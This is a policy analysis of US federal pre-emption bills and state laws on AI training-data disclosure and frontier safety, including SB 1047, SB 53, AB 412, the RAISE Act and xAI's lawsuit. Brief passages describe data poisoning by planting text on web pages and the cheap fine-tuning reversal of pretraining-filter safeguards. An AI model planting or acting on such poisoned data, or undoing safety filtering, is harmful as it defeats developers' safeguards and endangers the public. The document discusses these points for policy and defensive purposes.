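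Section 9 of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would pre-empt state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports that concern catastrophic risk. A state could not require a developer to disclose details of its training if the disclosure related to such risks. California's training-data law has a different purpose, so it would probably survive. A developer might still argue that the law is pre-empted because a list of datasets helps people assess dangerous abilities, and the bill does not address disclosure laws that serve both purposes.

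The position of training-data laws therefore changed more between June and July than that of frontier-safety laws:

| Federal proposal | State training-data disclosure laws | State voice-and-likeness laws | State frontier-safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Blocked for ten years | Possibly blocked for ten years | Blocked for ten years |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Five-year pause as a condition of broadband money | Exempt, but with limits on burdening AI | Five-year pause as a condition of broadband money |
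| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Blocked for three years | Probably unaffected | Replaced by federal duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Probably unaffected | Probably unaffected | Replaced by federal duties, with no end date in the clause |

Published accounts of the redrafting do not credit rightsholders with narrowing the pre-emption clause. Obernolte and Trahan had asked for comments on their draft, and safety groups had criticized its pre-emption as too broad, which is enough to explain the change. Americans for Responsible Innovation gave a mixed verdict in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

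The narrower clause also makes another alliance like the one in 2025 less likely. Record companies had good reason to fight a moratorium that threatened voice-cloning and disclosure laws, but they have little reason to fight a bill that replaces only state rules on catastrophic risk. Defenders of state safety laws may have to do without the music industry's support, though any who prefer the federal rules may benefit from having one fewer opponent.

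### Still no federal law

By September 2026, Senate majority leader John Thune was separately negotiating a bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The negotiators had published no text, so it was unclear whether the bill would override state laws on training data. They disagreed mainly over who should run the safety tests.

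The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Stan's account does not mention copyright as an obstacle, but it does mention that Cruz had cancelled a committee session planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child-safety legislation. If another issue drew the Senate's attention away from catastrophic risk that summer, it was child safety rather than the training-data dispute.

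The FRONTIER Act remains the main pre-emption bill formally before Congress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced and was still there. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, including the three on training data, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

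## Why did training-data laws and frontier-safety laws fare differently in American states?

While Congress argued over whether to override state AI laws, California was writing them on both training data and catastrophic risk, so it offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison of the two subjects. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a training-data bill and, the next day, vetoed a safety bill from the same legislature. A year later he signed a milder safety bill, and in August 2026 a tougher training-data bill died in committee. How much a bill required of developers therefore predicts its fate better than its subject does.

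### One weekend in September 2024

Newsom approved Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) on 28 September 2024 (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 2013*, 2024). Since 1 January 2026, anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system released since January 2022 has had to post documentation about its training data online, even if the system is free.

According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the documentation must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and type of items in them, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. Developers must also say whether the data contains copyrighted works or personal information, when they collected it, and whether they used synthetic data. Both small and large developers must comply, and there is no general exemption for open models.

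But the law requires only a "high-level summary", which it doesn't define, and sets no penalty of its own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the attorney general to enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition.

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required much more of far fewer companies. It applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write protocols for preventing catastrophes, submit them to the attorney general, and be able to shut down any model they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*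 (2024). The bill would also have imposed duties on companies that supply computing power and created a state Board of Frontier Models. The Assembly passed it by 41 votes to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI*.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected to regulating models by their size and cost, because a small specialised model might be just as dangerous and the public could get "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so a large model that only drafted invitations would have faced the same standards as one that helped run a power grid. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, and pointed to more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed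 in the previous 30 days.

AB 2013 fits that description reasonably well, since developers had already copied the data. But Newsom's second objection applies to it too, because the law requires the same summary for a hospital's chatbot as for a video game's. His first objection looks weaker in hindsight, because the safety law he signed in 2025 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

Lobbying probably mattered as well. OpenAI, Meta and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk supported it. Days before the veto, Newsom said that the decision on a bill like this "depends on who the last person on the call was". AB 2013 required little of developers, so they had less reason to fight it.

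The dozen other bills helped Newsom present the veto as something other than inaction. AB 2013 can't have helped much, because it was only one of them and his veto message doesn't name it.

### Hollywood asks for a safety law

On 24 September, five days before the veto, more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainment figures urged Newsom to sign SB 1047. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024) lists Pedro Pascal, Shonda Rhimes and Ava DuVernay among them. The president and chief negotiator of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also signed. The union and the National Organization for Women (NOW) each sent their own letters, according to NOW's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*.

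The Hollywood letter focused on catastrophic risk rather than copyright. Its signatories wrote that severe dangers from AI were no longer science fiction, and that many leading engineers and academics took them seriously. They told Newsom they wanted a leader who would stand up for everyone, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants". The actor Mark Ruffalo said it was sensible to put basic guardrails on a new technology before it did harm.

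The creators who signed the letter backed SB 1047, a California safety bill, even though it offered them nothing on copyright. They weren't trading their support for rules that would protect their own work, since Newsom had signed two bills that SAG-AFTRA wanted on digital replicas a week earlier. The letter thanked him for those and described SB 1047 as "about protecting everyone". In Brussels in 2023, by contrast, creators had defended binding rules on models because their own copyright clause depended on them.

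Their experience of AI may still have made them more willing to believe the warnings. Hollywood's actors and writers had gone on strike in 2023, partly over how studios would use AI. The Verge Today mentions sexual deepfakes and the fear that digital replicas would destroy acting jobs. These grievances overlap only partly with the dispute over training data, so the letter, which didn't change the outcome, is better evidence of a general distrust of AI companies than of a link between copyright and catastrophic risk.

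### The safety bill that Newsom signed

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It requires developers of models above the computing threshold to publish a report on each new model, with information such as its intended uses. It reserves the heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it;
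- summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

All developers above the threshold must report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

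SB 53 lacks SB 1047's shutdown requirement and doesn't make developers liable for a catastrophe. A developer with a weak framework can comply by publishing and following it. These terms probably made the bill easier for companies to accept, and Anthropic endorsed it before the final votes.

Newsom also had the evidence he had asked for. After the veto, he convened a group of experts on frontier models, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and two others. Their June 2025 report recommended greater transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener amended his bill to follow it. Congress still had not passed a federal safety law, and the moratorium on state AI laws had failed in the Senate.

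This explanation doesn't involve creators' groups. SB 53's sponsors were Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, none of which represents artists. If performers' unions lobbied for the bill, they attracted far less attention than in 2024. The law doesn't address copyright, and its passage didn't depend on the outcome of the training-data bill SAG-AFTRA was sponsoring at the time.

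### A right to ask about a particular book

AB 2013 doesn't require a developer to tell a novelist whether it used her book. AB 412, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025, would have done so. SAG-AFTRA sponsored it with the Concept Art Association and the National Association of Voice Actors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes how the bill worked by June 2026:

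1. The novelist proves who she is and gives the developer the Copyright Office registration numbers of her books.
2. The developer has 30 days to search its training data and other records for copies, including excerpts and files in other formats.
3. It sends her a list of the books it finds.
4. If it fails to answer, she can sue for $1,000 per violation or her actual losses, whichever is greater. Each day of delay is a new violation.

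She could usually ask about the same model only once a quarter. The bill exempted models trained entirely on licensed or freely available datasets, and models that universities or governments used only for non-commercial research.

The Assembly passed AB 412 by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. But Bauer-Kahan cancelled its first Senate hearing that July, and the bill did not move again until April 2026. Two Senate committees approved it in June, the second by 12 votes to none. The Senate Appropriations Committee then held it back on 13 August (*Senate Appropriations Hearing Results*, 2026), and the bill died when the legislative session ended.

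The bill had opponents outside the AI industry, including Creative Commons, the consumer group Public Knowledge and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). EFF (2026) argued in a letter of 1 June that nobody can reliably search the Copyright Office's records in bulk. Flickr, for example, may host both registered and unregistered photographs, and an owner may register a work after the developer has checked. EFF also feared that independent developers who modify existing models couldn't afford to comply.

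The 11 June version addresses part of the first objection. The owner would supply the registration number, so the developer would search its own records for a known work instead of guessing which of billions of files somebody had registered. Finding altered copies and short excerpts in a huge dataset would still be difficult. Five days later BSA (2026), which represents software companies, wrote that the bill's demands were "often impossible to satisfy".

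Opponents also objected to the penalties. If 2,000 authors each waited ten days past the deadline, a developer could owe $20 million even if none of them had suffered a loss. Bauer-Kahan agreed to an amendment giving developers 30 days' notice before a lawsuit so they could correct the problem. That would have protected a developer that was merely late, but not one that couldn't carry out the search.

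AB 412 also faced legal uncertainty. Federal law prevents states from creating rights equivalent to copyright. According to the Judiciary Committee's analysis, the bill probably didn't do this, because it didn't stop developers from training on a work or make them pay for it. But opponents argued that a state system would conflict with federal law, which already lets rightsholders obtain a subpoena before a lawsuit in some situations. The committee could not predict how a court would decide.

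A coalition of opponents also argued that AB 2013, California's first training-data law, had made AB 412 unnecessary, although a general summary of training data does not tell an author whether a particular book was used. How much this argument mattered is unclear, because the Appropriations Committee decides many bills at once and seldom gives its reasons.

The official list of supporters in 2026 contains unions, artists' groups, local Democratic clubs and campaigners for transparency. It contains no organisation known mainly for work on catastrophic risk, although SAG-AFTRA had supported the safety movement's bill in 2024.

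### The order reversed in New York

New York has passed a frontier-safety law but still has no equivalent of AB 2013. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature approved in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to changes that removed the ban and brought the act closer to SB 53. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

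New York Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored both the RAISE Act and the state's training-data transparency bill, and he did not make either depend on the other. The transparency bill passed the Assembly on 5 May 2026 and went to the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, according to PRIA's *Establishes the artificial intelligence training data transparency act*.

| Bill | Subject | Main demand on developers | Result |
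|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013, California | Training data | A general public summary | Signed, 2024 |
| SB 1047, California | Catastrophic risk | Safety protocols, shutdown controls, liability for harm | Vetoed, 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Catastrophic risk | Public safety frameworks, incident reports | Signed, 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Catastrophic risk | Public safety frameworks, incident reports | Signed in a weaker form, 2025 |
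| AB 412, California | Training data | Answers about individual works, with a right to sue | Died in committee, 2026 |
| Training data transparency act, New York | Training data | A public summary | Passed the Assembly only |

The three bills that governors signed mostly require developers to describe what they do. SB 1047 and AB 412 went further and gave somebody a strong reason to sue developers. New York's training-data bill is the exception, since it requires little but has still stalled in the Senate.

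Six bills are too few to establish a general pattern. A governor stopped SB 1047 and a committee stopped AB 412, possibly for quite different reasons. But none of the six outcomes appears to be a deal in which lawmakers gave up training-data rules to get safety rules, or the reverse. British ministers delayed action on one subject because of the other, but no state legislature did.

### What developers have posted

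The disclosures under AB 2013 are less informative than the law's 12 topics suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs by January 2026, and Sokhansanj considered them high-level and general, "OpenAI's particularly so". According to Popular AI, OpenAI describes the data for its systems together, sorts it into broad groups (public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data), and says it began collecting data around 2018.

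OpenAI's European summary for GPT-6 Astra is vague too, but it covers a single model, whereas readers of the Californian statement cannot tell which data went into which model. AB 2013 also has no equivalent of the EU's list of crawled domains.

xAI, which is suing to block the law, has also posted a disclosure that names only broad groups of data. An illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot Grok learned from her drawings might get a dataset's name and a range of dates from such a document, if the developer chose to be specific. She could then search that dataset herself. More often she would learn only that a developer had used public internet data, which she could have guessed.

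The state has not said whether it considers such answers adequate. If it does, AB 2013 will remain easy to obey and of little use to rightsholders. Demanding more would strengthen xAI's argument in court.

### xAI's case against disclosure

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the duty took effect. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company, now also known as SpaceXAI, makes two main arguments and adds that the law is too vague.

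xAI's property argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. Trade secrets can count as property, and xAI says that even a partial account of its sources would show rivals what data to collect. It can also point out that AB 2013 applies to models released before the law existed, when companies had less reason to expect disclosure. But xAI has to show that the law would force it to reveal a real secret, which is hard to believe when other developers have complied with very general statements.

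In early March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. He found xAI's property claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

The argument about speech has wider consequences. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. How strictly a court reviews a disclosure law depends on what kind of speech the law compels, and the parties disagree about that:

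| Standard | Who supports it here | What California would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | xAI | A compelling interest, and a law closely fitted to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Judge Bernal, provisionally | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without demanding more than necessary |
| Rational basis | California | A reasonable justification for requiring factual, uncontroversial information about a product |

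Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech and thought xAI was unlikely to win even under the intermediate standard. California says the information helps people compare AI systems. xAI replied that the benefit to consumers was far from clear. In a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information.

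xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and developers must still comply in the meantime. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, but the judges may have to choose a standard in order to decide it.

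### What the case could do to safety reports

If the Ninth Circuit adopts strict scrutiny for AI disclosures in general, developers could use the ruling against SB 53. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, SB 315, would also be at risk. Courts in New York and Illinois would not have to follow the Ninth Circuit, but they might find its reasoning persuasive. Even the intermediate standard would give companies a better basis for suing than the standard California wants. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would be less dangerous to the safety laws.

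SB 53 is better protected than AB 2013 against the property argument because it lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, and some of its reports go to the state instead of the public. The speech argument is harder to assess. A list of data sources is a statement of fact, whereas a safety framework also contains a company's judgements about which dangers are serious and what would be enough to control them. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with another of Musk's companies, X, against a California law that required social media platforms to report how they handled hate speech and disinformation, because the judges thought the reports would force companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to express opinions about catastrophic risk.

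California has a stronger reason to demand safety reports than training-data summaries, because preventing mass deaths matters more than helping customers choose a chatbot. SB 53 might therefore survive a strict standard that AB 2013 failed, especially if the judges ruled against AB 2013 because the consumer argument was weak.

The lawsuit has given safety groups a reason to defend a training-data law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed a brief supporting AB 2013 in July with almost 30 other signatories, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and child-safety organisations. AI researchers and the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence filed a separate brief, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation thought xAI's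 chance of winning was "probably pretty low", but that the possible damage was large enough to justify the effort.

xAI's own position is awkward. In 2025 it signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice but not the other two. In California it has attacked only the law on training data. But it chose a constitutional argument that doesn't separate the two subjects, and if the judges accept it in full, the next developer to sue could use it against a safety framework.

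## Does disclosing training data make models safer?

Safety groups defended California's training-data law in court mainly because they feared the precedent. Their defense doesn't settle whether such disclosures help anyone judge how dangerous a model is. A list of web domains can help an author find a copied book, but it doesn't show whether the developer removed papers on making viruses more transmissible, or whether the training data already contained the questions in a safety test.

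| Fact about the data | Use to a rightsholder | Use to a safety evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Which works and sites the developer copied | Finding her own work | Small, unless a source is rich in hazardous material |
| How the developer obtained them | Deciding whether to sue | Small |
| What the developer filtered out, and how many errors the filter made | Checking that it respected opt-outs | Judging what the model could have learned |
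| Whether test questions were in the data | None | Judging whether test scores mean anything |
| Whether outsiders could have altered the data | None | Looking for planted text |

Current disclosure rules mostly cover the facts at the top of this table. The EU's form asks how a developer removed illegal material, which doesn't include legal material such as published virology papers. California's AB 2013 does ask about cleaning and filtering, but the early answers are vague. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that even a fuller list of contents would not explain why developers chose or processed the data as they did.

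### Removing dangerous material before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering information about biological threats out of training data prevents a language model from learning about them. The team, from the University of Oxford, Britain's AI Security Institute and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on filtered versions. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

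The filter began with a list of suspicious terms that another AI model had extracted from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. It kept the roughly 92% of training documents that contained fewer than two of these terms. The strictest version of the filter discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

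The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about biological threats, but about as well on other subjects. On the hardest version of the test, where a model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. The team then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on 305 million tokens of threat-related text. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of this kind of training, but the filtered models remained resistant for up to 10,000 steps.

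A filtered model can still use dangerous information, though, if a user pastes it into the conversation or a search tool retrieves it. None of the defences the team tried withstood an attack that combined retrieved information with further training. The team also tested for factual knowledge related to weapons rather than the ability to make them, which is harder to test.

Two experiments in 2026 suggest that filtering has a stronger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed word fragments instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered models did about as well on medical text as ordinary models trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering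 in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models. The largest of these models became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but most of the loss was in retroviruses, and there was almost no loss for the family that includes influenza.

Maiwald and colleagues also found that filtering is cheap to reverse. Restoring their largest model's lost performance cost $47 to $79 in computing time. They estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would cost less than $100, even though it takes thousands of training steps. An attacker would also need some skill and a suitable collection of the missing data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, adds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

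An evaluator who knows that a developer filtered its data still needs to know what the filter removed, how often it made mistakes and how the finished model performed. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering but none gave precise details. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is hardly more specific. It describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and promises detection "for individual harms" in future. Some developers of biological models have been clearer. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and its developers have disclosed this.

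Full publication would also carry a risk, because a list of every document that a filter removed would show people which documents to use to restore the missing knowledge to a model. Authors need to know about particular works, but the public could learn most of what matters about a filter from its categories, error rates and test results.

### Leaked questions and planted text

Many safety tests are public, so a crawler can collect the questions. If it also collects the answers, a model trained on them may memorise them, and its score will partly measure memory. Such a leak makes the model look more capable than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, and could make it look safer on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

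Test scores can be misleading even when the questions have not leaked. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on their biology test, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. They had to discard the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

Finding leaked test questions requires comparing the test with the training text. A list of domains is not enough, because a site that hosts a test also hosts millions of other pages. EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1*, which introduces an open dataset, gives checks for leakage as one reason to publish training data. For developers that keep their data private, the practical alternative is to run the comparison themselves and publish the overlap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of 13 leading companies did so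 adequately.

Fear of copyright suits is a poor excuse for not disclosing how many of a test's questions appeared in a model's training data. A novelist could learn nothing about her book from a statement that 4% of them did. The disclosure might embarrass the company, however, because companies use high test scores to sell their models.

Tampered data is harder to address through public disclosure. An attacker might plant text on web pages, hoping that a developer will train a model on it and that the model will then misbehave. Google has given this danger as a reason not to describe its training data. The argument has some force because an exact list of sources would help an attacker choose where to plant the text, but it is weaker for well-known sources such as Common Crawl. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from looking for tampering, so confidential inspection would suit this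 problem better than either a public list or no access.

### Restricting the most hazardous data

Because an attacker needs data to reverse a filter, some researchers want to control access to the data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a paper in *Science*, proposes that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data and regularly review the restrictions. The proposal uses five Biosecurity Data Levels. A dataset recording which mutations help a virus spread between people might belong in a high level, because a model could learn from it to predict more transmissible variants. Almost all other biological data would stay open.

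More than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework that would treat certain biological data like sensitive health records, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). The White House is also pursuing the Genesis Mission, a plan to train AI on very large scientific datasets. The two aims can coexist if approved scientists get access that the public doesn't. Judd (2026) argues for managed access in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, partly because American biological data is scattered among incompatible systems and is already hard to use.

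The main drawback would be delay in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia author who admires the proposal, raises the question of how it would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Researchers needed to share data on the new virus quickly, and waiting for approval could have led to more deaths. An emergency exemption might help, but officials would have to decide on it before they knew how dangerous the virus was.

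These proposals aim to keep some data from reaching most developers, so they have little in common with the disclosure rules that rightsholders want.

### Do lawsuits make developers hide their data?

Disclosure can provide evidence for a lawsuit, which gives companies a reason to avoid it. In 2021 Anthropic published a paper describing a dataset drawn mostly from the Pile, an open collection that EleutherAI had assembled. Authors later cited that paper when they sued the company, according to *Anthropic sued for copying books to train Claude*, a forum post about the case.

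The Pile went offline under pressure from rightsholders because it contained a collection of pirated books, as Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* recounts. Researchers lost a standard dataset for training and comparing models. EleutherAI, which has an interest in the dispute but also knows the field well, says that lawsuits have "drastically decreased" companies' transparency but have not much changed where companies get their data.

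The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers a broader check. Researchers at Stanford and other universities award developers a point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. The averages come from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), from Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and from Wan and colleagues:

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
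|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20% | 34% | 31% on how developers acquired it; 15% on its size, make-up and availability |
| Outside access to the data | 20% | 7% | Included in the 15% |
| Computing power used in training | 17% | 51% | 26% |
| Overall score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the information | The researchers | The developers | Seven developers; the researchers for the other six |

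While lawsuits multiplied, the scores on training data rose in 2024 and fell in 2025. They rose partly because the researchers asked developers for information instead of searching for it. The drop is also hard to interpret, because the researchers had replaced or changed all but nine of the 100 indicators.

Bommasani and colleagues attribute the fall in outside access to legal risk, including liability for copyrighted, private or illegal content. But only two indicators cover access. On these, 10 developers earned four of 20 possible points (20%) in 2023, and 14 developers earned two of 28 (7%) in 2024. Both of the 2024 points went to the group behind StarCoder, an open model for writing code. With numbers this small, a change in which developers took part could account for much of the fall.

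Developers' openness about computing power is a useful comparison, since nobody can bring a copyright suit over the number of chips a company used. In 2024 developers became much more open about computing power than about data, which fits the view that lawsuits were discouraging disclosure of data. By 2025 they were secretive about both, so competition can evidently produce this much secrecy without the threat of copyright suits. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but not in 2025, although that figure would have been of little use in a copyright suit.

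Companies also differ too much for lawsuits to be the whole explanation. In 2025 IBM scored 100% on both measures of training data, while OpenAI scored 8% on acquisition and zero on the other measure. IBM sells mainly to businesses and advertises its data as trustworthy, contrasting its models with those trained on pirated material. It may have been more open because it had less to fear from a lawsuit, or because its customers asked it to be.

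Companies did not mention lawsuits when they told Wan and colleagues why they withheld information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google gave planted data as a reason for withholding details of its training data, and trade secrets as a reason for withholding details of its computing power. This is weak evidence against the litigation theory, because a company that feared a copyright suit would be unwise to say so in writing.

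Lawsuits have probably made developers less willing to name their datasets, especially those that contain books. This also hinders safety researchers, who need to know which datasets were used before they can search them. But lawsuits explain much less of developers' silence about how they filter data and whether test questions leaked into it, since they could describe both without naming any copyrighted work.

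### Records and staff that safety rules could reuse

A duty to disclose training data might still help safety indirectly. To complete the EU's form, a developer has to record where its data came from and make somebody responsible for the answers. The AI Office needs staff who can tell a good answer from an evasive one. The same records and people could later help answer questions about hazardous data.

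There are some signs of this. Wan and colleagues report that companies set up internal procedures to answer the Index in 2024. The researchers also matched their 2025 indicators to the categories in the EU's form so they could measure the law's effect. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the Index, helped write the EU code of practice. In August 2026, the AI Office sent developers questions about copyright and about safety in the same week.

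None of this shows that work on copyright made a safety rule more effective. Developers can also quickly stop disclosing information when no law requires it. The number preparing their own reports for the Index fell from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025. Google did add harmful manipulation to its safety framework after the EU code named it as a risk, but in that case one safety document influenced another. No regulator appears to have publicly described using a training summary to assess a catastrophic risk.

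Technical methods for copyright compliance may be the best prospect for reuse in safety work. A company that built a tool to answer authors' requests under a law like California's failed AB 412 could also use it to search its training data for leaked test questions or hazardous papers. Removing duplicates from training data helps with both copyright and privacy, because it makes a model less likely to memorise a novel or a person's address.

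### Access without publication

Regulators could get much of the information they need confidentially. Under its existing power to demand documents, the AI Office could ask a developer to describe its filter, provide a sample of the filter's mistakes and report any overlap between the training data and safety tests. None of this would give a competitor the dataset or an attacker a list of hazardous papers. But rightsholders would gain little unless the office could also tell them whether the dataset included their works.

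Another option is to disclose training data only to vetted researchers. The owners of the hazardous documents used for the *Deep Ignorance* filter share them only with people who register or apply. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) describes a fuller system, in which access depends on how risky a tool is, who the user is and whether their purpose is legitimate. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, designed the system for AI tools, but the same checks could govern access to training data.

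A search service would come closest to serving both groups. It would let an independent body query a developer's dataset without taking a copy. An evaluator could submit 500 test questions and learn how many were in the dataset, and a novelist could submit her book and learn whether it was there. The first two editions of the Index gave a point for this kind of access, and almost no developer earned it.

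Developers would have good reason to resist the part of the service meant for novelists, because every match could become evidence in a lawsuit. Lawmakers could limit the service to safety queries, which developers would accept more easily but which would not help authors. Developers could instead publish a figure for how much their training data overlaps with safety tests, which would avoid that conflict without giving anyone access to the data.

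## Have data grievances drawn attention away from catastrophic risk?

Disputes over training data could have slowed safety law even where no bill covered both subjects, because legislators have limited time and the public can follow only so many causes. The claim is that governments gave catastrophic risk less attention, or passed weaker rules on it, than they would have if authors, artists and privacy groups had not complained about training data.

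*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the reverse claim, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. For this to be true, the talk has to cause some change, such as more hype and investment in AI, and that change has to draw effort away from addressing present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the investment, which is that ChatGPT attracted it and the faster development that followed made people worry about extinction.

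The claim about data grievances has to pass a similar test. The disputes must have used up something scarce that safety rules needed at the same time, such as committee hearings, officials' time or political favours. Politicians must also have been willing to use it for safety if the disputes hadn't taken it. This last condition is the hardest to show, since a minister no longer occupied with copyright might turn to child safety or hospital waiting lists instead.

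### Four mechanisms

Data disputes could crowd out safety rules by taking time or support the rules would otherwise have had. They could also affect safety rules in other ways, some of which would help.

| Mechanism | Likely effect on safety rules | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for legislative time | Delay | Leaders give a safety bill's slot or drafters to a data bill |
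| Bundling that adds opponents | Delay or defeat | People who accept the safety clauses oppose the bill because of its data clauses |
| A wider coalition | A better chance of passing, or of surviving an attack | Creators' groups lobby for safety clauses or win votes that safety groups could not |
| Anger that carries over | More public support | People angry about copying become readier to back rules on unrelated dangers |

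In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner distinguish between a legislature's committees, which can work on many subjects in parallel, and its leaders, who can take up only a few at a time. In the US Congress, copyright bills usually go to the judiciary committees, whereas the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. A hearing on one subject therefore takes little time from the other. The two would compete for time in the full chamber, but the three federal bills on training data have not advanced far enough to take up much of it.

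Data grievances more plausibly compete with catastrophic risk for attention where institutions have limited capacity. The EU's AI Office has to enforce copyright and safety duties with the same limited staff, and a British minister can introduce only a few bills in each session.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives a reason to expect the opposite effect. Kingdon argued that chances to legislate come in short "windows", often after a crisis or an election, and that a window for one subject can help open one for a similar subject. Events in the European Parliament in April 2023 fit this well. Alarm about ChatGPT gave members a reason to write duties for AI models, and they added the copyright clause within days.

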